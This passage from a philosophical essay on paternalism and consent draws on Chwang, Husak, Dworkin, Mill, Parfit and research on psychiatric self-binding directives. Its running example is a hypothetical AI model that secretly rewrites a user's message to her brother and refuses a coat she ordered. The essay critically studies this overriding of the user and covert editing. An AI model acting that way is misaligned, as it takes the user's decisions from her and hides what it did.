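Van De Veer rejects the common defense of interference that the person will be thankful later. Someone who has a right, he argues, keeps it until she gives it up. If Ruth had a right to send her own words to her brother, she still had it when the assistant changed them, whatever she says next month. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) quotes Van De Veer calling the idea that later consent could give up an earlier right "surpassingly mysterious" and asking whether it needs causes that work backwards in time. In a later book, Van De Veer adds that the person might be struck by lightning before consenting, which would make the morality of the interference depend on luck.

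Chwang argues that the objections to subsequent consent apply just as much to prior consent, which everyone accepts. In his view, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. People can do this after the event. When a graduate student cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission, Chwang replied that he didn't mind.

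Being glad of an interference's outcome is different from not minding the interference. In Chwang's example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, unaware that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be delighted with the outcome and still demand payment for the ruined bag. This counts against the friend who expects thanks. Suppose Ruth's brother answers the softened message warmly and the two of them make up. When Ruth finds out, she may be glad of the reconciliation but furious that a program changed her words.

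Chwang answers the objection about luck by distinguishing what happens from what someone reasonably expects to happen. If permissibility depends on the facts, luck can undermine prior consent as well, because somebody might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation. If it depends on reasonable expectation, the surgeon acts permissibly, and so does a person who interferes with good reason to expect later consent, even if a bolt of lightning then prevents it. Chwang argues that critics are wrong to judge prior consent by expectations and subsequent consent by facts.

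This seems right in principle, but for an assistant the practical difference is large. A surgeon who relies on prior consent can check what the patient said, while someone who relies on later consent has nothing to check yet. Chwang allows that relying on later consent may be much chancier. He also accepts that, if expectations are what count, the authority to interfere comes from the justified expectation and not from the consent itself. An assistant would base that expectation on its own model of Ruth, and if it then kept quiet about what it did, nobody would find out whether the expectation was right.

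Husak has more basic objections to what Dworkin, in an early article, called "future-oriented consent", meaning what a child will later welcome. Billy's father has to decide about the vegetables at dinner, and he can't use an answer that depends on Billy's opinion in twenty years. Billy may also change his mind several times, and it is unclear which opinion should count. If a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have an opinion, nobody would conclude that his father was wrong about the vegetables. Welcoming something is also not the same as consenting to it. A man whose wife leaves him may later marry someone he loves more and be glad that she left, but she can't claim in the divorce settlement that he consented.

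A person's later opinion of an interference does affect whether it may be repeated. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on Mill, discusses a person who is stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge and then condemns the interference. The condemnation does not make the original interference wrong, provided nobody knew in advance that he would not consent, but it does make any further interference wrong. By the same reasoning, if Ruth discovers that the assistant softened her message and objects, it has no excuse for softening the next one.

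### Whether prior consent does any work

Husak also doubts that explicit consent given in advance helps justify an interference once the person objects. He holds that paternalism is justified when it is reasonable, and he judges this by five considerations, none of which is consent: how minor the interference is, how valuable its aim is, how likely it is to work, how badly placed the person is to make the decision, and whether the one who interferes has a suitable relationship to them, as a parent does.

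Husak tests this with two gamblers. Many American states let people put themselves on a list that bars them from casinos, in some cases for life. Smith signed up for a lifetime ban, and years later he asks the manager to let him place a modest bet. Jones is like Smith in every relevant respect except that he never signed up. Husak argues that the manager should treat them alike. If it is right to turn Smith away, that is because gambling would harm him, and it would harm Jones just as much.

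Husak supports the thesis with an example. Before a party, Eric gives Jill his car keys and begs her not to return them if he gets drunk. He and Patricia get equally drunk, and Jill finds the keys that Patricia has mislaid. It would be strange for Jill to keep Eric's keys but return Patricia's. However, drunk drivers kill other people, which is reason enough to keep both sets. The casino is a fairer test because the gambler is the main person at risk. The thesis is harder to accept in that case, since barring Jones, who never asked to be barred, seems worse than holding Smith to a ban he requested. Husak himself calls his thesis tentative and his intuitions on the topic "frail and unstable".

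He suggests several reasons why prior consent seems important even if it does not justify anything by itself:

- It may shift the burden of proof, so that Smith has to show why the manager should let him in.
- It is evidence, since a man who bans himself for life probably thought that he had a serious problem.
- It entitles other people to try harder to persuade him.

Husak illustrates the last of these with a friend who asks you in the morning not to let him skip the gym. When he wants to stay home that afternoon, you may remind him forcefully of what he said. If he still declines to go, Husak thinks you must respect his present choice.

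Husak also has a misgiving about the thesis. By signing up, Smith may have created a special relationship with the casino that permits it to turn him away, and the casino has no such relationship with Jones. If so, consent helps to settle who may interfere, though not whether the interference is reasonable. Husak is undecided about whether a special relationship is needed at all.

For a similar comparison, suppose Nora has the same assistant, income and plan to save for a flat as Ruth, but has never told the assistant to do what she would want on reflection. Both women order the coat. On Husak's view, if it would be wrong to refuse Nora, Ruth's instruction does not make it right to refuse Ruth. It may entitle the assistant to argue with Ruth, since she has invited at least a firm reminder about her savings, whereas Nora could reasonably resent a lecture.

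In the case of the phone plan, by contrast, Ruth's consent clearly makes a difference. If the assistant signed Nora up for a contract without asking, it would be taking a liberty with her money and her name, but Ruth had asked it to handle such things. This is compatible with Husak's thesis, which concerns people who object at the time, and Ruth does not object.

Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, makes a broader case against using consent to defend hard paternalism. He argues that most such arguments are either incoherent or lack moral force, and that the few that avoid both problems depend on beneficence, the aim of doing someone good. In the coat example, if Ruth still consents to the refusal when it happens, the assistant is not overriding her. If she stopped consenting when she ordered the coat, the assistant can point only to her statement from some weeks earlier. A defender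 would have to show that her earlier consent still holds despite her later order, and may be tempted to do so by saying that the refusal is good for her, which is the paternalist's reason.

### Definitions that look at the delegate's attitude

Some philosophers define paternalism by how one person treats another's judgment, without making the absence of consent a separate condition. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) groups several of these accounts as "rational will" views, which hold that a paternalist disregards another person's will and substitutes his own supposedly better judgment.

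Seana Shiffrin gave an influential version in 2000. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, an undergraduate thesis, quotes its four parts. One person acts paternalistically towards another when her behaviour:

- aims to affect the other person, or matters that are properly for that person to decide, or aims to avoid such an effect;
- substitutes her own judgment or agency for the other person's;
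- concerns the other person's interests, or matters legitimately under that person's control;
- rests on the view that her own judgment or agency in these matters is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior.

Shiffrin's definition of paternalism is broader than most because the paternalist need not aim at the other person's good. For example, she counts it as paternalism when a colleague replaces a manager's memo with a better one for the sake of the manager's staff.

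According to Cholbi, Jonathan Quong's 2011 account holds that paternalism involves a negative judgment about someone's abilities, such as her practical reasoning, her willpower or her management of her emotions. On this account, the paternalist need not think that he would do any better. A man who hides his sister's cigarettes because he thinks she has no willpower can be acting paternalistically even if he smokes heavily himself.

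On Shiffrin's definition, a delegate who acts as asked is usually not being paternalistic. An accountant who prepares a client's tax return is dealing with her affairs, and he surely thinks he is better at tax than she is. But he has not substituted his judgment for hers, because she judged that he should do it. Cholbi argues more generally that we can believe our judgment is better than someone else's without treating her paternalistically, as long as her consent is at least minimally rational, because her consent supplies the judgment we act on. In Shiffrin's own example, hiding a smoker's cigarettes without her consent is paternalistic even if she agrees that she ought to quit. If she had asked someone to hide them, hiding them would be part of her own plan.

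The charge is harder to avoid under Quong's definition. The accountant may have a very low opinion of his client's grasp of tax, and if a negative judgment were enough for paternalism, anyone who hired help because she was bad at something would be hiring a paternalist. A natural reply is that the delegate's reason for acting matters. The accountant prepares the return because his client asked him to, and he would do the same for a retired tax inspector who was too busy. A delegate who acts because he thinks his client can't be trusted with her own affairs is closer to paternalism even when she has asked for his help, though the insult is slight if she has already said the same of herself. On this reading, consent removes the charge only when it is the delegate's reason for acting.

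With an assistant, the relevant reasons are its designers'. They can write a rule like "handle whatever the user has handed over" without any opinion about the user's competence. But if they write "block purchases that conflict with the user's savings goals", they are assuming that users can't be relied on to control their spending, before any particular user has asked for anything.

Under both definitions, the assistant can choose the phone plan without acting paternalistically. Refusing to buy the coat is paternalistic under both, because Ruth has decided she wants it and the assistant acts on a different judgment, thinking hers mistaken or weak. The client's request to the accountant supplied a judgment that was otherwise missing. Ruth's old instruction can't do that here, because she has since judged this purchase for herself. The same is true of the message, which she asked the assistant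 to send as written. Cholbi also notes that consent may defeat the charge of paternalism without defeating other charges, such as deception or manipulation. Even if Ruth had agreed to let the assistant edit her letters, hiding the edits from her would need a separate defence.

Cholbi also remarks that psychiatric patients can agree in advance to forcible treatment during periods of incompetence, and that using force on them is then not paternalistic. A defender might cite this remark, but those patients have agreed to force, and for a particular condition. Ruth is competent when she orders the coat, and she never agreed that the assistant could refuse her anything.

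Cholbi's theory also helps to judge how serious the paternalism is when the charge stands. He divides practical reason into three powers: recognizing that something is worth considering, deciding which of the available aims to pursue, and carrying out the decision. In his example, a recovered alcoholic wants to keep her adult child from drinking. She could interfere with the first power through a long campaign of censorship, so that drinking never comes up as a possibility. She could interfere with the second by exaggerating the dangers of alcohol so that the child decides against it. If the child has already decided not to drink, she could interfere with the third by hiding a call from a friend on his way to a bar. Cholbi thinks interfering with how someone carries out a decision is relatively minor, because it leaves that person's own aims in place, and interfering with the choice of aims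 is worse.

On this account, weak paternalism is generally less serious than strong paternalism. Refusing Ruth the coat to protect a plan she still puts first is an example of weak paternalism. An assistant could avoid ever having to refuse her an expensive coat by quietly leaving such coats out of everything it showed her. By Cholbi's reasoning that would be worse still, and it could easily be mistaken for ordinary gap-filling.

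Giving someone reasons is usually not paternalistic, because it leaves the decision to them. But Cholbi, citing George Tsai, adds that people can offer reasons in a way that shows distrust, for example by overwhelming someone with arguments while pressing for a quick answer. One short reminder about the flat need not show distrust.

### What Ruth actually agreed to

Agreeing to a standard does not by itself mean agreeing to everything done under it, because people consent to acts under particular descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* includes the description in the structure of consent, in which one person agrees to another doing something to them, described in a certain way. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

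Ruth agreed to let the assistant help with her calendar, mail and shopping in ways that followed her reflective wishes. That is very different from agreeing to "sending my brother a message I didn't write", even if the assistant would count both as handling her mail. Similarly, a woman who hires a gardener and tells him to do what is best for the garden has agreed to weeding, pruning and much else she never thought about. If he cuts down her grandfather's pear tree, he can't defend himself by showing that the garden is better for it. He should have asked her first, because felling that tree went beyond what she agreed to when she hired him.

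A delegate still doesn't need permission for every act, since requiring it would make delegation pointless. The gardener may prune the roses without asking, and the assistant may pick a phone plan, because anyone giving such instructions would expect them to cover such choices. But that expectation comes from what the person said and the circumstances in which she said it. If she has told the gardener to leave the pear tree alone, her general instruction no longer covers it, even if pruning it would be best for the garden. Ruth's request to send the message as written was just as explicit.

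Ruth was not silent about the coat, but she never withdrew the instruction, and a defender may take that as tacit consent. Carter allows that consent can be tacit, as when a chairwoman asks whether anyone objects and nobody speaks. But everyone in that meeting knows what the proposal is, has a chance to object, and understands what keeping quiet will mean. None of this is true of the changed message. Even Chwang, whose account of consent is undemanding, warns that having no attitude to something is different from not minding it. Ruth's silence about the phone plan is better evidence of consent if the assistant told her what it had chosen and how to cancel. Even then, it suggests only that she accepts this plan and is little guide to what else she would accept.

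The remaining possibility is that Ruth would agree if asked under the right conditions. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and appealing to it is sometimes reasonable. *Hypothetical Consent* (Enoch 2017) opens with an unconscious patient who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for one, and she can't give it, but she surely would have, and perhaps that is enough. Enoch argues that the usual objections to giving hypothetical consent moral weight do not always succeed.

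Relying on hypothetical consent seems much harder to defend when the person can speak. Phipps-Morgan discusses the philosopher Scoccia's view that interference is permissible if a choice is irrational and the person would consent to the interference if she were fully rational and well informed. Scoccia himself warns that most people strongly want to run their own lives, so interfering even with an irrational choice may impose someone else's values on them. Phipps-Morgan adapts the view and concludes that doctors may give a transfusion to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused one after careful thought. A theory of what a patient would say if she were more rational therefore produces consent both for Enoch's patient, who has said nothing, and for a patient who has explicitly refused.

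Hypothetical consent can't rescue this defence of the assistant. The defence was attractive because it rested on something Ruth did. If a prediction of her agreement is enough, her instruction is unnecessary, and the assistant could treat Nora the same way given an equally good prediction. The defence also already assumes that refusing the coat is what Ruth would want on reflection, so inferring her consent from this only restates the assumption. Ben-Moshe counts correcting someone by the standard of her own ideal self as a form of paternalism.

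Predictions about Ruth can still properly guide how the assistant uses a permission she has already given. When she has asked it to choose a phone plan, it should choose the one she would prefer if she compared them herself, and a good model of her will help. If it isn't sure whether it has her permission, it can ask her.

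## When may an earlier instruction outweigh what the person says now?

Asking the user what she wants now doesn't help if she expected beforehand to give the wrong answer. A man trying to give up online betting may hand his bank card to a friend and tell her not to return it, whatever he says later. When he calls at midnight and demands the card, the friend knows what he wants now but still has to decide which instruction to follow. Many people would say that she respects him by following the earlier one. This is the strongest kind of case for overriding what a person says now, so it matters why it is convincing and whether Ruth's case resembles it.

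### Odysseus at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to leave him there however much he begs. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), uses the story as an example of real consent to later force. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore Odysseus even if he claims to have changed his mind, because Odysseus gave the order to guard against such a change. The crew do nothing wrong by leaving him tied up, whether his consent removes the paternalism or only justifies it.

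The case is convincing because Odysseus settled so much beforehand. He told the crew that the danger was the Sirens' song and that they should keep him tied up, but only until the ship had passed. He also told them that he would object and what to do when he did.

When someone gives an order that conflicts with an earlier one, the new order is normally good evidence that they have changed their mind, and the earlier one lapses. But Odysseus had told his crew that he would beg to be released if the Sirens' song took hold of him, so his begging shows only that it has. The crew may discount only the kind of objection he predicted. If he shouts that the ship is about to hit a rock, or that the rope is strangling him, they should listen, because he never asked them to ignore that. The crew could not have heard such a warning with wax in their ears, which is a weakness in his plan.

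Dworkin contrasts Odysseus, who asked his crew for the specific measure they took, with citizens under paternalistic laws. At most, these citizens have agreed to a system of government whose officials may protect them in certain limited ways. He calls this agreement "a more-or-less blank check" and concludes that it needs carefully defined limits. Ruth's instruction to do what she would want on reflection is much closer to the citizens' agreement than to Odysseus's order.

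He proposes two limits on governments. The authorities must bear a heavy burden of proof to show what the harm is and how likely it is. They must also use the least restrictive means, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. For irreversible decisions that people make in great distress, he suggests an enforced waiting period instead of a ban. He imagines a board that would have to meet and talk with anyone planning suicide, although the person would not need its approval.

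Ruth's assistant would struggle to meet these standards if it refused outright, because milder measures would protect her savings nearly as well. She can probably return the coat, so the least restrictive option is to buy it, remind her about the flat and tell her the return deadline. If the shop doesn't take returns, the assistant could ask whether she would like to wait until morning.

### Mill's two limits on binding oneself

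In *On Liberty*, Mill makes an exception to his rule against interfering with people for their own good. He says the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He argues that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.

Dworkin thinks part of this argument fails, because the man chooses freely and may be right that the contract serves his interests. The better reason for refusing to enforce it is to preserve his ability to make later choices. Odysseus's order easily passes this test, since he gives up his freedom briefly to avoid losing all of it.

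Ruth's instruction seems harmless by the same test as long as she can withdraw it. Suppose that after the argument about the coat she types, "stop doing what I'd want on reflection and just do what I say". An assistant that took the old instruction literally might ask whether she would want this on reflection, and conclude that she was annoyed, that the arrangement was good for her and that she would be glad to have kept it. If it then carried on as before, she would be unable to end the arrangement, and her instruction would have become something like Mill's contract, although she never agreed to that. An order to end the delegation therefore has to take effect whatever the assistant thinks of it, unless she has clearly arranged otherwise.

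Mill sets another limit in his *Principles of Political Economy*, in a passage that Dworkin quotes. He usually trusts people to judge their own interests, but not when someone tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him at some distant time. He thinks we should defer to a person's judgment when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience, but that we have much less reason to defer when the person formed it beforehand and cannot reverse it even "after experience has condemned it".

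This limit counts against Ruth's earlier instruction. When she gave that instruction, she had used the assistant for a year and knew how well it handled her calendar and mail, but it had never refused her anything. She finds out what that is like when it refuses her the coat, so her later judgment about whether she wants an assistant that refuses her is better informed.

The less someone knows about what she is binding herself to, the sooner the arrangement should end. Odysseus had never heard the Sirens when he had his crew tie him to the mast, and relied on a warning from the goddess Circe. That seems acceptable because he was binding himself so briefly. If he had asked his crew to keep him off ships for the rest of his life because of that one warning, they would have had good reason to reconsider if he later asked to sail again.

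The philosopher Joel Feinberg, a leading critic of paternalism, gives people more power over their own futures. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson explains that for Feinberg, a person's sovereignty over her own life includes the power to give up nearly all her rights, even for the distant future. A past voluntary choice can therefore limit what she may choose today. In one of Arneson's examples, young adults take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, nobody may stop them for the sake of their older selves, just as nobody may cancel a loan because the borrower will later think it unwise.

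Ruth's instruction differs from a borrower's commitment, though a defender could say that she too used her authority over her own future when she typed it. A borrower commits himself to a lender for a stated sum, and the lender hands over the money because of that commitment. Ruth gave an order without committing herself to anyone, and someone who can give an order can normally give a different one later. Feinberg also asks for a higher degree of voluntariness when a choice risks greater or less reversible harm. By that standard, being tired of questions is a poor basis for giving up control over one's own money, even if it is good enough for a choice about phone plans.

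### When the later refusal is a change of values

Odysseus loses his judgment for an hour and then recovers it. People also change their minds slowly and for reasons, and an earlier self may dread that just as much. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking is a corrupted later self.

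In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife might reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that her husband cannot now release her from it.

The Russian was at least as careful as Odysseus. He named the danger, specified the response and predicted that he would change his mind. But it is much less clear that his wife should refuse him, because his later judgment may be sound. He may have spent twenty years running a farm, raising children and reading history, and come to think that his plan was foolish. He could reasonably call the plan naive, although his younger self would call the change of mind corruption. If the earlier self always won such disputes, people would stay bound by opinions they were certain of when young.

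The peasants stand to gain the land, so the wife has a reason to keep her promise apart from her husband's own good. Without anyone like them, the earlier instruction loses much of its force. Suppose that at 25 Ruth told an assistant never to let her give up painting for an office job, and at 40 she asks it to accept an offer from an insurance firm. Hardly anyone would think the assistant should refuse, even if at 25 she had predicted this request and called it a betrayal.

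An earlier instruction can outweigh what a person says now only if she predicted a failure of judgment, such as panic, intoxication or an episode of illness, that she could recognise as a failure both before and after it. Predicting that she would change her mind is not enough. Odysseus can recognise his failure of judgment once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, but the older Russian does not think his judgment has failed.

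Ruth may want the coat because she has had a bad day and forgotten about the flat, or because she has decided over several weeks that she is tired of living so frugally and that the flat can wait a year. The assistant has trouble telling which, because the order looks the same in both cases. If it relies on a year of her messages, it will tend to miss the second possibility, because most of those messages date from before she changed her mind.

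### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients make arrangements like Odysseus's. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after his Roman name, is an instruction to treat the person during a future crisis even if she then refuses. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* explains that she writes it knowing she will probably refuse. Such directives suit conditions that come in episodes, above all bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of depression and of mania. Someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful, hardly sleep and spend her savings in a week.

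Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, describe how such a directive works. While she is well, the patient and her clinicians write down her early warning signs and the treatment she wants when they appear. A partner, relative or friend who knows the signs agrees to watch for them and raise the alarm. The clinicians must then establish that the circumstances she described have arisen and that she has lost mental capacity, meaning the ability to make treatment decisions based on her own values. Scholten and colleagues hold that overriding her refusal would be impermissible if she still had capacity.

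Without a self-binding directive, the law often makes clinicians wait until a patient is in serious danger, and by then she may have lost her job or her marriage. In the interview study *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), one Dutch patient said that doctors could never have admitted her in time because her episodes did not reach the level of danger the law required.

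#### What Dutch law requires

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with specific legislation on these directives. It introduced them in 2008, and a new Act on compulsory mental health care replaced the rules on 1 January 2020. According to Scholten and colleagues, the patient must be at least 16 and have mental capacity, which an independent physician must confirm. She writes the directive in consultation with the professional who treats her. It must describe the circumstances in which she wants compulsory treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for stopping it.

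German law makes advance directives generally binding, but doctors can treat a patient against her current wishes only if the ordinary criteria for compulsory treatment are met. She cannot use a directive to replace these criteria with her own. England and Wales also have no specific provision for letting an earlier instruction override a patient's current wishes. Researchers there have proposed that patients use an existing kind of advance document to request an early assessment, which two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to carry out.

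Scholten and colleagues report that legal authorisation under the Dutch safeguards can take more than four weeks, while a patient can fall seriously ill in days. Van Melle and colleagues support a faster procedure in which the psychiatrist and the person the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours. They want directives to work better, but even their proposal gives the patient a hearing before anyone acts against her will.

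#### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, *The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2021) reports the largest survey on the subject. In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. In a "self-binding statement", a person asks for her care plan to be respected even if she no longer agrees with it when she is ill. Of the respondents, 77 percent thought this was a good idea, split almost evenly between "definitely" and "probably", while 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent were against.

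Gergel and colleagues then analysed the reasons that 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of this group, 82 percent supported the idea, 7 percent were ambivalent and 12 percent rejected it. Support was higher in this group partly because ambivalent people were much less likely to explain themselves.

Nearly nine in ten supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Many described a definite switch into a different state, and some said that they become another person. Fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment or reducing the risk of suicide. Some saw the directive as a way to keep control, including one who wrote that giving staff permission to detain her if necessary "gives back the power to me".

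About half of the 65 people who rejected the idea had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan. Two in five argued that their thinking can still be valid when they are ill, and the same share objected on principle, for example because the plan would violate their rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another said that mania made her happy and productive and moved her life forward, and she expected a psychiatrist to press her into agreeing to hospital treatment for it. Her case is closer to the older Russian's than to Odysseus's because she disagrees with psychiatrists about what makes her life go well, and testing her capacity would not settle that disagreement.

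The survey has serious limits. Only 5.6 percent of the mailing list replied, counting carers as well as patients, and the respondents were mostly white, female and well educated. People already interested in planning their care were probably more likely to answer. The question also began "Some people think", followed by the favourable view, which may have encouraged agreement.

It is also unclear how many respondents were endorsing compulsory treatment. The question was about respecting the contents of a plan, and a plan can refuse treatment as well as request it. *Why have I not been told about this?* (Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019), the first report on the same survey, found that 68 percent thought a plan should cover requests for hospital treatment, but 20 percent wanted it to include refusing all medication. Some of those who liked the idea of a binding plan may have wanted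 it to prevent treatment.

One result bears on Mill's demand for experience. Among the people who gave reasons, 193 had been compulsorily detained at least once, and 165 of them, or 85 percent, supported self-binding. Unlike Ruth, who had no comparable experience, they knew what it was like to have a psychiatrist overrule them, and most would still allow it to happen again.

Evidence from people who have lived under a directive is much more limited. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven Dutch patients who had one, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most of them valued directives for giving patients more say over their care. Some thought a directive could make compulsion unnecessary, because reminding a patient of what she wrote may persuade her to accept treatment. But few Dutch patients write directives, and the study did not include people who had considered one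 and decided against it. The researchers also found the patients through professionals who worked with directives.

The interviews also show how hard it is to tell when a directive applies. One patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and she finds it hard to say where ordinary excitement ends and early mania begins. Another patient's sister rang the clinic to say that the patient was getting ill. Staff had seen the patient the day before and thought she was fine, but within weeks it was clear that the sister had been right. If clinicians who have met the patient can misjudge her condition, an assistant working from her messages could easily do so too.

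Later work broadly favours these directives. Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced that a team from Germany, Britain and the Netherlands had reviewed the literature, interviewed patients, relatives and professionals, and concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. According to Scholten and colleagues, interviewees in the three countries rarely raised the worry, common among ethicists, that the person who signs a directive and the person who later refuses treatment are not the same self. This suggests that people with these illnesses usually see an episode as an interruption of their lives and expect to return to their former views, though it doesn't refute the worry.

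Evidence also suggests that advance planning reduces compulsion. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance planning cut involuntary commitments by about a quarter. These results are for advance plans in general, most of which contain no self-binding clause.

Some human rights bodies reject the whole approach. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning, but it denies that impaired capacity justifies taking decisions away from anyone, and it calls for an end to involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want to plan their own involuntary treatment, and that a ban would take this choice from them.

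None of this evidence supports overriding a competent person. Some theorists have proposed directives that would apply whether or not the patient still has capacity, but most respondents in the British survey seem to have assumed that a directive would be acted on because the patient had lost capacity. They argue for self-binding on the grounds that they are not themselves when they refuse. That argument doesn't apply to Ruth, who is well when she orders the coat.

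### Blocking a scam

An assistant could do for a user roughly what the crew did for Odysseus. Suppose Ruth's father, Walter, is 78 and uses the same assistant. Last year a caller claiming to be from his bank kept him on the phone for an hour, until he bought $2,000 worth of gift cards and read out the codes. Scammers like gift cards because anyone with the code can spend the money at once, and the victim rarely gets it back. One quiet Sunday, Walter tells his assistant to block calls from known scam numbers until the end of June. During that time, it should also refuse to buy gift cards for more than $50 unless he has talked to Ruth first, even if he says that it is urgent.

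In March, a man posing as a police officer calls Walter from a new number and says his grandson is in jail. Walter tells the assistant to buy $1,500 worth of gift cards and says there is no time to call Ruth. The assistant refuses, reminds him of his earlier instruction and offers to call her.

This override seems justified. Walter knows the danger from experience, he described it, and he predicted that he would say the purchase was urgent. He is now frightened and believes something false. A mistaken block would delay him a few minutes, but without one he would probably lose $1,500. *Beneficent Intelligence*, which uses an older adult shopping with a virtual assistant as one of its examples, holds that a system assists someone only if it helps him advance the plans that matter to him. The block protects savings that Walter wants to keep and leaves the rest of his shopping alone.

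Husak would ask whether the assistant needed Walter's instruction at all. It could probably warn any customer who suddenly ordered $1,500 worth of gift cards, and perhaps hold the order for a few minutes, which even a soft paternalist would allow. But it may make a grown man ring his daughter before he spends his own money only if he has consented to that, as Walter did.

The instruction can also apply where it isn't needed. In April, Walter wants to give his niece a $200 gift card for her wedding. He is calm, and nobody has phoned him. The wording of his instruction covers the purchase, but its purpose does not. He talks to Ruth for two minutes and buys the card. Without that option, the instruction would stop him from giving an ordinary present when there was no danger. Blocked calls need a similar remedy, such as a list he can check, because otherwise he would never know if the assistant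 had turned away his doctor.

Deciding how Walter should be able to cancel the block is harder. If he can switch it off at once, the scammer will tell him to, but if he has to wait until July, he is stuck with a rule he may come to dislike for good reasons. He could deal with both problems by arranging in advance for any cancellation to take effect after 24 hours, which is longer than most callers can keep him frightened. This is Dworkin's waiting period, except that Walter imposes it on himself.

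### Conditions for a binding earlier instruction

These cases suggest that an earlier instruction may prevail over what a competent adult says later if:

- she gave it freely, with a clear head, and knew from experience or good information what she was guarding against;
- she described the danger and what the delegate should do about it;
- she made clear that the delegate should disregard her later objection;
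- the delegate has evidence, apart from the objection itself, that she is in the state she warned about and has not simply changed her mind;
- the delegate does no more than the danger requires, and she can end the arrangement once that state has passed.

The conditions can be looser when less is at stake. For example, a friend who has promised not to let you have a second slice of cake doesn't need to involve an independent physician. The conditions should be stricter when the restriction is severe or lasts a long time, which is why Dutch law sets strict conditions before a hospital may hold someone against her will.

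The instruction "Do what I would want on reflection" best meets the requirement of free and informed choice. Ruth was competent and nobody pressured her. But she knew her assistant only as something that carried out her orders, so she had little idea what a refusal would be like.

She described no danger and no response. She typed the instruction because she was tired of questions, and it reads more naturally as guidance for decisions she had left to the assistant than as self-binding. The best case for self-binding may be that the phrase "on reflection" describes the danger well enough, because it implies that she sometimes wants things without reflecting and doesn't want the assistant to act on those wishes. But someone who wants another person to ignore her later orders usually says so, because it is such an unusual thing to ask.

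The requirement of separate evidence is the hardest to meet. Odysseus's crew could see that the ship was near the Sirens, and Walter's assistant can see that Walter has ordered $1,500 worth of gift cards in a hurry. Neither the crew nor the assistant needs a theory of what the man truly values. Ruth's assistant has only the order for the coat and its own view that she would reject the purchase on reflection. If it treats the order as unreflective because the order conflicts with that view, then every order it disagrees with will count as a lapse, and she can never show that she has changed her mind. This would be true even if the assistant's predictions were usually right.

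The message to her brother comes closer to meeting the conditions. Anger passes, and most people recognise it in themselves. The assistant could see it in what Ruth wrote, and she could not take the message back once her brother had read it. Few people would have complained if the assistant had offered to hold the message for an hour. Instead, it rewrote the message and sent it, which was as irreversible as sending the original. Ruth had never asked it to do that, whether calm or angry.

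Ruth's instruction also had no end date, although that would matter less if she could always withdraw it. Refusing her the coat went well beyond what was needed to protect her savings, since she could have returned it.

She could easily have given an instruction that did bind her, such as "Until Christmas, if I order clothes for more than $200 in the evening, hold the order until noon the next day and ask me again, even if I tell you not to wait." The assistant could then have held the coat order overnight even if she told it not to, and she would have had little ground for complaint. If she still wanted the coat at noon, the assistant would have had to buy it.

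## How informed and how specific must a general permission be?

Walter knew what his assistant would refuse to buy. Ruth told hers to do what she would want on reflection, without knowing that it would reword her messages or turn down her orders. She also did not know how it would make these decisions, for example whether it would give one grumble about her clothes as much weight as months of talk about the flat. Critics say that someone who cannot foresee what a delegate will do, or on what grounds, has agreed at most that it will do something, and so has not agreed to what it does.

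This objection complains both that Ruth's consent was not specific, because it named no particular acts, and that it was not informed, because she did not know what mattered about those acts. A patient who signs for a gallbladder operation without hearing about its risks gives specific but uninformed consent. An investor who has followed a fund manager's work for years and lets him run her savings as he sees fit gives informed consent that names no particular purchase. Ruth's instruction was weak in both respects.

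Critics can't reasonably demand complete knowledge, because people delegate partly to avoid acquiring it. If Ruth had to study every phone plan the assistant might choose, she could just as well choose one herself. The dispute is therefore about how much knowledge is enough. Doctors, medical researchers, privacy regulators, lawyers and fund managers face the same problem.

### What a blank check may cover

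When Dworkin compared consent to a system of government with "a more-or-less blank check", he was not saying that nobody should sign one. People know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, and he thinks it prudent for them to take out what he calls "social insurance policies" against their own worst decisions. Besides requiring a heavy burden of proof and the least restrictive means, he asks which kinds of decision rational people would let such a policy cover, and suggests three:

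- decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, such as taking a highly addictive drug;
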